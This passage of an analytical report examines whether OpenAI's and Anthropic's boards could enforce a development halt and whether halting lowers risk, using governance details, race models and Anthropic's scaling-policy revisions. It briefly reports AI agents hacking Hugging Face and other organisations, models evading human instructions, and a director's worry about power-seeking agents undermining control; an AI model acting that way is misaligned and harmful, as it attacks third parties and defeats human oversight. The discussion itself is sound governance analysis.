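Some of the board's difficulties were avoidable. Sutskever thought that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced. A better-prepared board could have lined up a successor whom the staff respected, explained itself on the first day and talked to Microsoft beforehand, though it might still have lost. Toner and McCauley concluded in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". One failure is weak support for a general rule, but it is good evidence for their claim, which was only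 that self-governance is unreliable.

In the months that followed, OpenAI lost some of the people most likely to support a halt. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led a team on long-term AI risks together, both resigned in May 2024. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike joined Anthropic. Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, told Observer that people who did not share Altman's vision seemed to have quit or been forced out.

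### How OpenAI's oversight has changed

The SSC can now block a release, but it began as a much weaker body. When OpenAI announced it in May 2024, its role was to advise the board, and Altman led it. Kreps did not expect the other members to have nearly as much say as Altman. Zico Kolter, who has no seat on the Group's board, now chairs the committee.

The overlap between the two boards makes an open fight between them unlikely. It also means few Foundation directors would consider a proposed halt without having already worked on the company's commercial plans. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit lawyer who has worked on charities' subsidiaries, told Stokel-Walker that for directors with both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

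Paul Christiano, the only other Foundation director without a seat on the Group's board, attends its meetings as a non-voting observer and sits on the SSC. He explained why he joined the board in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He thinks AI systems could take over AI research within anywhere from several months to several years, and that rapid improvement could then produce superintelligence. Developers currently train AI agents to earn as much reward as possible, and he worries that this could lead the agents to seek power and undermine human control.

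Christiano put the overall risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these figures were subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. His remedies for developers include "slowing development as necessary", though he also thinks countries need to coordinate. The SSC therefore has at least one member who could plausibly vote for a halt. But he is only one member, and he wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

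The chief executive still ordinarily decides whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Altman or his designee then decides whether the model is safe enough. That decision stands unless the SSC intervenes. To block a release, the SSC would often have to overrule Altman, whose dismissal the staff once reversed.

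OpenAI's executives ordered temporary pauses in 2026, but this does not show whether the company would obey the board if those executives opposed its order.

### Whether the committee would know enough to act

The SSC cannot stop a danger that nobody tells it about. The agreement with California's attorney general lets Kolter attend the Group's board meetings as an observer and see the safety information that its directors receive. This is an improvement, but it would not have solved Toner's problem. She complained that Altman kept information from the board itself, and Kolter cannot learn from the directors what they don't know.

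Directors who distrust management's reports need other sources. In 2023 they relied on a secret memo from Sutskever, much of which was second-hand. Employees who can speak openly to directors would be a better source, as would outside experts with access to the company's records. A dispute in the autumn of 2026 raised doubts about both sources.

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They addressed an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the SSC and two advisory groups (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, when it investigated how OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face that summer. Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

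OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that, according to Balesni, the company told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property. In the letter, he and his colleagues wrote that he had discussed his outside work with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked OpenAI to remove the access but it had not, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

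OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October, in a statement that Financial Express reprinted in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also promised to go ahead with contracts for outside safety assessors, whom the three researchers had urged OpenAI to keep.

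Neither side has published enough evidence for an outsider to tell who is right. If the company's account is accurate, it had a legitimate reason to act, since directors also need staff to handle secrets carefully. In either case, the SSC has a problem because it depends on information from employees whom the executives can dismiss, and these three warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that Wang told the remaining staff she feared others would follow unless they took a stand.

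OpenAI employees were afraid to speak out before this dispute. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause.

### Two staff letters

Some OpenAI employees have also organised in favour of caution. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", a 2026 petition that popularised the word "pacing" for controlling how fast AI advances. In 2023 the board had no comparable list to help it find staff who would back a halt.

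The petition is still much weaker evidence than the 2023 letter of what employees would do. More than 700 people, nearly everyone at OpenAI, threatened to resign unless Altman returned. The 394 who signed the petition were a far smaller share of a company that now employs thousands, and signing it does not require anyone to resign. An employee who wants the whole industry to slow down can also oppose a halt at OpenAI alone, especially if he expects competitors to overtake it.

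A few hundred supporters could still make a large difference to a halt. The board would need enough of them to stay, keep the models secure and explain the decision to their colleagues, but it wouldn't need them to build anything. If those who signed include the people who run training and security, the board could enforce a halt even while many others left. If they mostly do safety or policy research, they could help the board argue its case but not carry out the order.

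### Anthropic after its flotation

Anthropic has tried to protect its mission by dividing power between a trust and its founders. It sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. The price closed at $97.17 that day, and the company raised more than $107 billion, including private sales, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

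The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The seven founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. They decide by majority how to use it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Public investors cannot outvote either the trust or the founders, so if both wanted a halt, investors could sell their shares or sue but could not vote in a new board.

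An order to stop that only the trust supported would be much less likely to be obeyed. The trust's four directors could outvote the other three, but many employees would probably side with the founders, who include the chief executive and the president. The founders also helped to choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the design was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus that the board, rather than management, decides whether to release a dangerous model.

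Anthropic's rules also allow others to overrule the trust. The design the company described in 2023 let a large enough majority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Under the structure in the new prospectus, the founders and employees can overrule the trust by voting together, according to the blogger thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If so, they would not need to threaten to leave, which is how OpenAI's executives and staff defeated their board in 2023.

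Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the company also tells investors it cannot assure them that it will achieve its "Company Purpose" of developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. The first warning would help directors defend a halt against angry stockholders, but neither statement commits them to order one. According to thezvi, Anthropic also makes clear that it will not slow down alone, and claims that it will lose to rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research.

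The founders have a lot to lose from a halt. Each had about 240 million shares at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the first day's closing price, each founder's shares were worth roughly $23 billion. They have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces their personal interest in the share price, but like the OpenAI Foundation, they would have less to give away if the company stopped.

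Computing contracts may limit the length of a halt more than any vote would. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the flotation, so it could pay for a year's halt from its reserves even if it sold nothing. But those reserves plus the money from the flotation would cover only about a quarter of its commitments. To halt for much longer, Anthropic would need to keep selling its existing models, renegotiate with its suppliers or transfer the computing capacity to others, most likely other AI developers.

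## How can a board work out whether stopping lowers the risk?

Even if the staff obey and the money lasts, a halt serves the mission only if it makes a catastrophe less likely. That depends mainly on how rivals behave after the company stops, and on whether the danger comes only from the first developer to reach a dangerous capability or from every developer that reaches it. If only the first developer poses the danger, a careful company should stop only if it expects this to make its rivals much more careful. Stopping usually helps if every developer adds to the danger, even if rivals become somewhat more reckless.

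### When only the first developer matters

A small model shows what the board has to estimate. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates of any real company's risk. Suppose that several developers are approaching a dangerous capability, that one of them will certainly reach it, and that only the first one's system can cause a catastrophe. Let s be the chance that the board's company is first, a the chance of catastrophe if it is, and b the chance if a rival is. If the company carries on, the overall risk is

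s·a + (1 − s)·b

If the company halts, a rival will be first, and the risk is b′, the rival's figure after the halt. Halting is safer when b′ is below the risk of carrying on, which means that it must have fallen below b by a fraction larger than

s·(1 − a/b)

In this report, "race relief" means the fall in rivals' risk-taking when one competitor leaves. For stopping to lower the risk, the board needs more race relief if its company was likely to win the race or is much safer than its rivals.

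If a company has a 30% chance of being first, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% if it is first and 20% if a rival is, the overall risk if it carries on is 17% (0.3 × 10% plus 0.7 × 20%). If it stops, a rival will be first, so stopping lowers the overall risk only if it cuts the rivals' risk from 20% to below 17%. That proportional cut, the race relief, has to be more than 15%. If the company has a 60% chance of being first, the overall risk if it carries on is 14%, and the race relief has to be more than 30%.

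| Chance of being first (s) | Company's risk (a) | Rivals' risk (b) | Risk of carrying on | Change in rivals' risk at which a halt breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 17% | Fall of 15% |
| 60% | 10% | 20% | 14% | Fall of 30% |
| 30% | 20% | 20% | 20% | None |
| 30% | 25% | 20% | 21.5% | Rise of 7.5% |

If the company is exactly as dangerous as its rivals, the risk is the same whoever wins, so a halt is justified if it eases the race at all. If the company is more dangerous, a halt can lower the risk even if its rivals become slightly less careful.

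A halt could also make b′ larger than b. An influx of staff like the one Microsoft was ready to accept in November 2023 could help a rival move faster than its safety work allows. If the rivals' risk rose from 20% to 22%, the company in the first row would raise the overall risk from 17% to 22% by halting. Halting would lower the overall risk only if the company's own risk were above about 27%. Departing staff could instead lower the rivals' risk if many of them worked on safety and their new employers listened to them.

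According to the replacement argument, stopping achieves nothing or does harm because a less careful developer takes the company's place. The argument depends on two assumptions, that a is below b and that b′ is no lower than b, and it is correct if both hold. The model can't be used to check these assumptions, which requires evidence about how careful rivals are and how quickly they fill a gap.

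### When every developer adds risk

The answer changes if any frontier developer can cause a catastrophe, including those that finish second or third. Suppose three developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing one. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 14.3%. If one company stops, the chance falls to 9.8%, unless its rivals become more dangerous as a result. Each remaining rival's risk would have to rise from 5% to about 7.4%, or by nearly half, to cancel that reduction.

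Even a company that is safer than its rivals adds some danger. If its own risk is 2% and its two rivals' risk is 5% each, the total risk is 11.6%, and stopping lowers it to 9.8%. A rise in each rival's risk from 5% to about 6% would cancel that gain. A careful company reduces the total risk less by stopping than a careless one does, but in this model stopping raises the risk only if rivals become more dangerous in response.

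Whether stopping lowers the risk depends crucially on what happens after the first developer succeeds. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post on the game theory of AI development, assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or prevent anyone from building it. On that assumption, if the first one is safe, everyone is safe from then on, so it matters enormously which developer wins, however many lose. In a comment below the post, its author accepts that if a loser's AI could also cause doom and the risk was high enough, pausing could be the best choice whatever the other side did.

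Each assumption probably fits different dangers. A developer that is behind in the race could still build a system that escapes its control and breaks into other companies, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, or a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, so it makes sense to add up the developers' risks for these dangers. A permanent seizure of control by one dominant system is closer to the winner-only model. A board worried mainly about such a seizure therefore needs more race relief to justify stopping than a board worried about accidents and misuse.

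A board that adds up the companies' risks as if they were independent will also overestimate how much stopping lowers the total. Developers train their models in similar ways, so a method that fails at one company may fail at the others too. If a shared flaw would cause the same catastrophe at every company, closing one of them lowers the risk very little.

### How rivals respond in the classic race model

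The board still needs some idea of how large race relief might be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this kind. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. As in the winner-only model, the losers' precautions make no difference.

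Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the team's "enmity" towards that rival, so at an enmity of 1 it is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it is as good as the team's own success. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Risk rises with enmity between teams. It also rises when skill matters less, because cutting precautions is then a more effective way to win. Risk rises too when teams know their own or each other's skill, because a team that knows nothing about anyone's skill can't tell how much safety it would have to give up to win. In most cases risk also rises with the number of teams, so when one team leaves, the others usually become safer.

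How much the risk falls when one team leaves the race depends on what the teams know about skill. With maximum skill and enmity both set to 1 and no team knowing anyone's skill, including its own, the formula in Armstrong and colleagues' paper gives a 67% risk with three teams and 50% with two. That is a race relief of 25%, more than the 15% needed in the first worked example. If each team knows its own skill, or everyone's, the risk falls only from 75% to 67%, a relief of about 11%, which would not be enough. The comparison is rough because all the teams in the model follow the same rules and none is inherently more careful.

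A team's departure increases the danger in one situation, when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill. Only weak teams then cut precautions, and with fewer teams the winner is more likely to be weak. For a maximum skill of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3.1% with three teams and 4.7% with two.

The risk also depends on which team leaves. When everyone's skill is public, the strongest team wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity. Suppose three teams have skills of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and enmity is 1. The leader's safety level is 0.3, so the risk is 70%. If the second team drops out, the leader can take more precautions and still win, and the risk falls to 60%. If the third drops out, nothing changes. But if the leader drops out, the remaining two teams are closely matched, and the risk rises to 90%. A board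 whose company is ahead should therefore consider the gap between the rivals it would leave behind.

### What later models add

Several economists published race models in 2026, and they disagree about how much rivals would slow down. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes doom more likely. By the same reasoning, winding the company down could shift resources towards safety if the remaining firms took over its staff and computers, since fewer firms would then share the same total.

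The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which a company has a reason to slow down alone, because rivals should respond to a credible commitment to caution by slowing down too. Closing the company is about as credible as a commitment can be, but rivals may expect a temporary halt to end as soon as investors complain.

Beyond a certain market size, however, firms in the model keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Each would suffer anyway if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. A board should therefore not treat a rival's decision to continue as evidence that the rival thinks continuing is safe.

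Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a weaker response. He models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and add to a shared danger. When all three race, each puts half its computing power into making its models more capable, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. That risk is an illustrative figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If one laboratory almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce their share of computing power only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A common rule that held all three to the same low level would cut the risk to 6%.

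Most of the fall from 75% to 57% comes from removing the laboratory's own contribution. By Gan's formula, the risk would have dropped to about 61% even if the other two laboratories had not slowed. Their restraint therefore accounts for only about 4 of the 18 percentage points, and cuts the danger from each of them by roughly a tenth. This halt is worthwhile because every laboratory adds danger. In the first worked example, only the winner matters, so cutting the danger from rivals by a tenth would not justify a halt by the company. Gan also finds that rivals may speed up in response to a small restraint if the prize for winning is small compared with what each laboratory keeps regardless of who wins.

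In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, racing is the only stable pattern. If it is high, the firms can sustain a safe pace, and racing at full speed is no longer stable because a leader gains by slowing briefly even when its rival never does. If the danger is moderate, both racing and a safe pace are stable. In one example with moderate danger, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, slowing first is worthwhile.

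The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would slow down more readily if they also counted society's losses, as a mission-bound board must. They also find that a safe pace is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest models, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information increases danger. The results differ because the teams in their older model choose their precautions once and cannot respond to each other afterwards. Real developers can respond, so a board that halts development would do better to let rivals verify the halt.

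*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler game. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, each of two developers prefers to pause once the risk of doom exceeds 10%, provided it expects the other to pause. If it expects the other to build, it prefers to build too, because it might win. But a board that serves humanity should not value winning for its own sake, so the chance of winning gives it a reason to build only if its company's victory would be better for the world than a rival's.

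There is little evidence from people, as opposed to mathematical models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. If developers behave similarly, the companies chasing a leader would feel less pressure to develop unsafely once it stopped. The opposite happened in the example where the leader left two evenly matched teams. But one of those teams would still be behind the other, so the experiment does not show that the pressure would disappear.

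A halt may also remove one of rivals' reasons for holding back. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms sometimes delay entering a market to learn from a competitor's experiments. If the company that usually releases first stops, the others have to run the risky experiments themselves. They might wait longer, or they might release a dangerous model without the warning that a competitor's experience would have given.

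### The unilateralist's curse

A board that has made these estimates honestly can still be wrong, and so can its rivals. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, describe what happens when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgment of the common good. The person who most overestimates the action's value is the one who takes it. The more people there are, the more likely it is that somebody overestimates it enough to act, even if nobody is selfish or biased.

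If each of N developers has a probability p of wrongly judging a dangerous step to be safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five developers, that chance is 67% even if each is wrong only 20% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also applies when one person can block something that needs everyone's cooperation. If only one company could build a valuable technology, an opponent of a halt could fairly say that its frightened board was blocking the technology because it happened to have the gloomiest estimate. But when several developers are capable, one board's halt can't stop the others, while one developer's decision to proceed can expose everyone to the danger, so the curse is a stronger reason to doubt a decision to proceed than a decision to halt.

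One company's halt may not lower the risk much. If one of the five developers refuses to take the step whatever its own estimate, the chance that at least one of the other four wrongly takes it is still 59%. Shared mistakes reduce the effect further. If all five rely on the same faulty safety test, they will be wrong together 20% of the time, and one company's refusal will make no difference. Halts may also leave the race to the developers with the most optimistic estimates, because the boards most worried about the danger are the most likely to stop.

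Bostrom and colleagues suggest requiring stronger evidence before acting alone. In one of their examples, people's errors in estimating the value of an action vary as widely as the true values do. If two people can each act alone, each should act only if they estimate the benefit to be more than about half a standard deviation above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to a full standard deviation. A board deciding whether to train a more dangerous model should ask whether it would still trust its safety estimate if every other developer had looked at the same evidence and refused to train the model.

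A board considering a halt should ask why other developers disagree with it. But those developers have commercial reasons to continue, so their decisions are weaker evidence than the judgment of informed people with nothing to gain.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) also recommend deferring to existing laws and institutions. That would not usually prevent a board from halting its own company, since the law gives it that choice. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post that criticises the general advice to conform, notes that even Bostrom and his colleagues concede that history does not clearly support it. The narrower point about developers doesn't depend on the advice to conform. It requires only that several developers could each cause the harm alone.

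### Benefits, delay and bias

Comparing probabilities of catastrophe leaves out other things a board should weigh, including moral reasons that do not depend on outcomes and the benefits of AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues for an internationally coordinated halt but lists slower access to those benefits among its drawbacks. If AI could soon cure serious diseases, people who might otherwise have lived would die during a long worldwide halt.

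The world should lose much less if one company halts than if every developer does. If rivals would quickly take the company's place, they would also supply most of the benefits. The world would then lose mainly what the company would have done better than its rivals, such as offering cheaper access or giving away more of its profits. Opponents of a halt therefore cannot consistently claim both that it would leave the danger unchanged and that it would deprive humanity of the technology.

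Delay itself can reduce the danger, because safety research can continue while more capable models are held back. Gan calls the reduction in danger from one more month the "value of a month". In his main example, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. But existing models can also cause harm during the extra months, and if safety research makes no progress, waiting only prolongs exposure to that harm. A board that stops to gain time therefore has to keep its safety researchers working, and should share their findings with the developers still building AI.

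A company that stops alone can gain time only while it is ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents an illustrative model of a leader and a follower six months behind. In that model, the leader can pause for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. Even if the leader chooses the best moment and uses the time for safety work, the risk of catastrophe is 29%, compared with 6.7% if both pause for 24 months. A company that is not in the lead gains little time for anyone by stopping, though it may still remove a source of danger or reduce the pressure on others.

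Bias in the board's estimates of a and b may matter more than any of these omissions. OpenAI began as an alternative to Google, and Anthropic as a more careful alternative to OpenAI. At most one developer can be the safest, so if five each believe they are, at least four are wrong. Some of this error would occur even if everyone were honest. As Bostrom and colleagues explain, the highest of several estimates tends to be too high, and a company with an unusually high estimate of its own safety is also especially likely to use it to justify continuing.

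The OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company and the overlap between the two boards both encourage directors to underestimate how much stopping would ease the race. Directors may also have a personal interest in speed. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* observes that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing could live or die depending on when it arrives. A director who already wants to stop can make the opposite mistake and overestimate the effect, but she has much less financial incentive to do so.

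A modest error in the company's estimate of its own risk (a) can change whether stopping lowers the risk. The company in the first worked example put its own risk at 10% and its rivals' at 20%, so it needed race relief of more than 15%. If its true risk is 18%, it needs only 3%. Paul Christiano's risk estimates would not help the board, because they cover the whole industry without separating OpenAI from its rivals. It would do better to have outside experts assess each developer's safety measures without being told which company is which, though the experts would need information that rivals may refuse to provide.

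## Would a halt hand the lead to less careful developers?

If a frontier developer halted, rivals could take many of its customers within weeks, but they would not necessarily reach the next dangerous capability sooner. Whether the new leader would be less careful depends on which company stopped and which was next in line. The argument that less careful rivals would replace a halted developer combines these separate questions. It assumes that rivals are close behind, that they would take the company's staff, customers and capital, that they are less careful, and that a developer that stops loses its influence on safety research, industry norms and law. Anthropic made the fullest case for this argument in February 2026, when it withdrew a promise to pause.

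### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy listed capability levels and the safeguards each required. If a model was about to reach a new level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to pause development and deployment.

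The promise always had an exception, which widened over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection, and it said it would then press the US government to act. The promise therefore already depended on what rivals did, though many readers thought it was binding.

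In May 2025 Anthropic introduced the safeguards for one of these levels, which were meant to stop its models from helping people make chemical and biological weapons. The later levels would have been much harder to meet. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite at Anthropic, gave his own reasons for the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He understood the later levels to require protecting model weights from state-backed thieves, and he saw no plausible way to do that within about two years unless Anthropic paused, perhaps for years, or restricted its models so tightly that the effect was similar.

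Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer contains the promise. Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused to build safeguards and others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful companies could no longer study safety or serve the public. Anthropic wrote only that this could make the world less safe, and that the situation had not yet arisen. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, went further, saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

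Anthropic now promises to maintain its existing safeguards whatever its rivals do, and presents the stronger ones as recommendations for the whole industry. It also publishes a list of non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams:

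- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Williams and Freund point out that this reverses Anthropic's starting point. The company used to begin with strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals lagged, but it now begins with weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

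Anthropic had two other reasons for the change. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests could not show clearly when a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But neither those tests nor a longer laboratory trial showed that the risk was high. A company that paused on such evidence would struggle to persuade others to join it. Karnofsky also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities, because the opposite conclusion would have forced a pause. He doesn't think Anthropic has made any unreasonable judgments as a result.

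Williams and Freund reply that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted others to act. They argue that a company that reports an unacceptable risk and then justifies deployment will not cause the same alarm. They also worry that companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. They nevertheless came to view the new policy more favourably, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept.

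Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. In July, it wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it would "strongly consider pausing" for safety even where no commitment requires it. On 30 November it announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Version 3.4 still contains the replacement argument, so Anthropic evidently treats that argument as a reason not to promise a pause in advance, which is a much weaker conclusion than that a pause is always wrong.

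### How close the rivals are

There is good evidence that rivals are close behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, found that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best models in 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in November 2026 that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that the gap between American and Chinese models is generally six to twelve months (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

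The seven-week figure measures how long a company stays in front, not how far behind its rivals are. Two companies with equally advanced research can swap the lead every few weeks if they release models in turn. Public rankings also miss models that a company uses only internally. Karnofsky notes that Anthropic finds it very hard to know how capable its competitors' models are, particularly the unreleased ones. Anthropic could therefore have a substantial lead without the clear evidence that would trigger its promise to delay.

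Close competition also weakens the replacement argument in one respect. If five developers are nearly level, a rival will probably reach the next dangerous capability first whether or not the board's company stops, so the company gives up little by stopping. In the model where only the winner matters, a company with a 20% chance of being first and half its rivals' risk needs race relief of only 10% to justify a halt. A board can't consistently claim both that its rivals are right behind it and that its lead is decisive for safety.

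Amodei's estimates also limit one of his arguments. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him as calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. This argument counts against American developers stopping together for longer than their lead over China. If only one of them stopped, the others would probably still be ahead of China.

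### Losing customers and losing the next advance

A business that pays to use one developer's model can usually switch quickly to another's, and has a reason to as soon as a rival releases something better. A company that halted training but kept selling its existing models would lose customers more slowly, though at the current pace rivals might overtake those models within weeks.

Replacing the company's next advance is harder. Suppose the leader would reach a certain capability in six months and its nearest rival in nine. If the leader halts and nothing else changes, the capability arrives three months later. To cancel that delay, the rival would have to work 50% faster, doing nine months' work in six. Extra revenue would take time to help, because the rival would first have to use it to hire researchers and get computing power. Hiring the leader's researchers or renting its computers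 would help much sooner.

A rival can more easily make up the delay from a halt when the advance is further away. If the leader would need 24 months and the rival 27, the rival has to work only about 13% faster to finish in 24.

A board that halts to delay the next advance should therefore worry less about its customers than about who gets its researchers and chips. It can keep some researchers by giving them other work. Anthropic, for example, is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects during its delay, according to Mathur. Chips are harder to keep from rivals, because a company that no longer trains models has a strong reason to let others use computing capacity it is still paying for.

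A halt might also slow followers because they learn from the leader. They can read its research, hire its staff, see from its products what is possible, and train their own models on its models' answers (distillation). Anthropic says distillation is a concern for its more capable models, and it is moving more of its research into secure computing environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. These precautions make sense only if others could gain from its work. If the leader stopped training, it would create fewer new secrets for others to steal, and if it blocked a release, they couldn't copy answers from the new model. But the lead changes hands so often that followers could soon learn from another company, so the effect would be large only if the leader were far ahead.

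The evidence that capital would leave is mixed. Karnofsky predicted in February 2026 that if Anthropic paused alone, it would "look deluded and over-alarmist" and would probably help its rivals raise money and recruit. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that when the company did pause a release, its shares rose on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, and investors would probably react differently to a halt with no end date. Amodei referred to "costly delays" in launching models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Still, Karnofsky had tied his prediction to the political climate of the time, and by November, KTVU reported, calls for caution had gained support after a series of incidents in which AI models evaded human instructions.

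### Are the rivals less careful?

A board needs to compare its company's care with that of the developer likely to take the lead after a halt, because the least careful developer in the industry may be far behind.

The incidents of 2026 do not clearly separate careful developers from careless ones, because models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all attacked outsiders. KTVU lists an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, three organisations hacked by Anthropic's models, three companies hacked by Google's Gemini and another hacked by Meta's Muse. Counting incidents is a poor way to rank the companies, because those that look harder find more. The way the cases came to light slightly favours Anthropic, which found its three by reviewing 141,000 test runs, while Google disclosed its own after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

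Competition may also make a careful company less careful over time. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, using their governance documents, public statements and reports of internal disputes. It finds common problems, including ethics staff with less authority, weaker means of escalating concerns and pressure to deploy quickly. It concludes that competition can weaken oversight even where the formal structures remain. The study is qualitative and leaves out Anthropic, so a board can't use it to determine which developer is safest. But it does give a board reason to doubt that its company's present safeguards will last if the company keeps competing.

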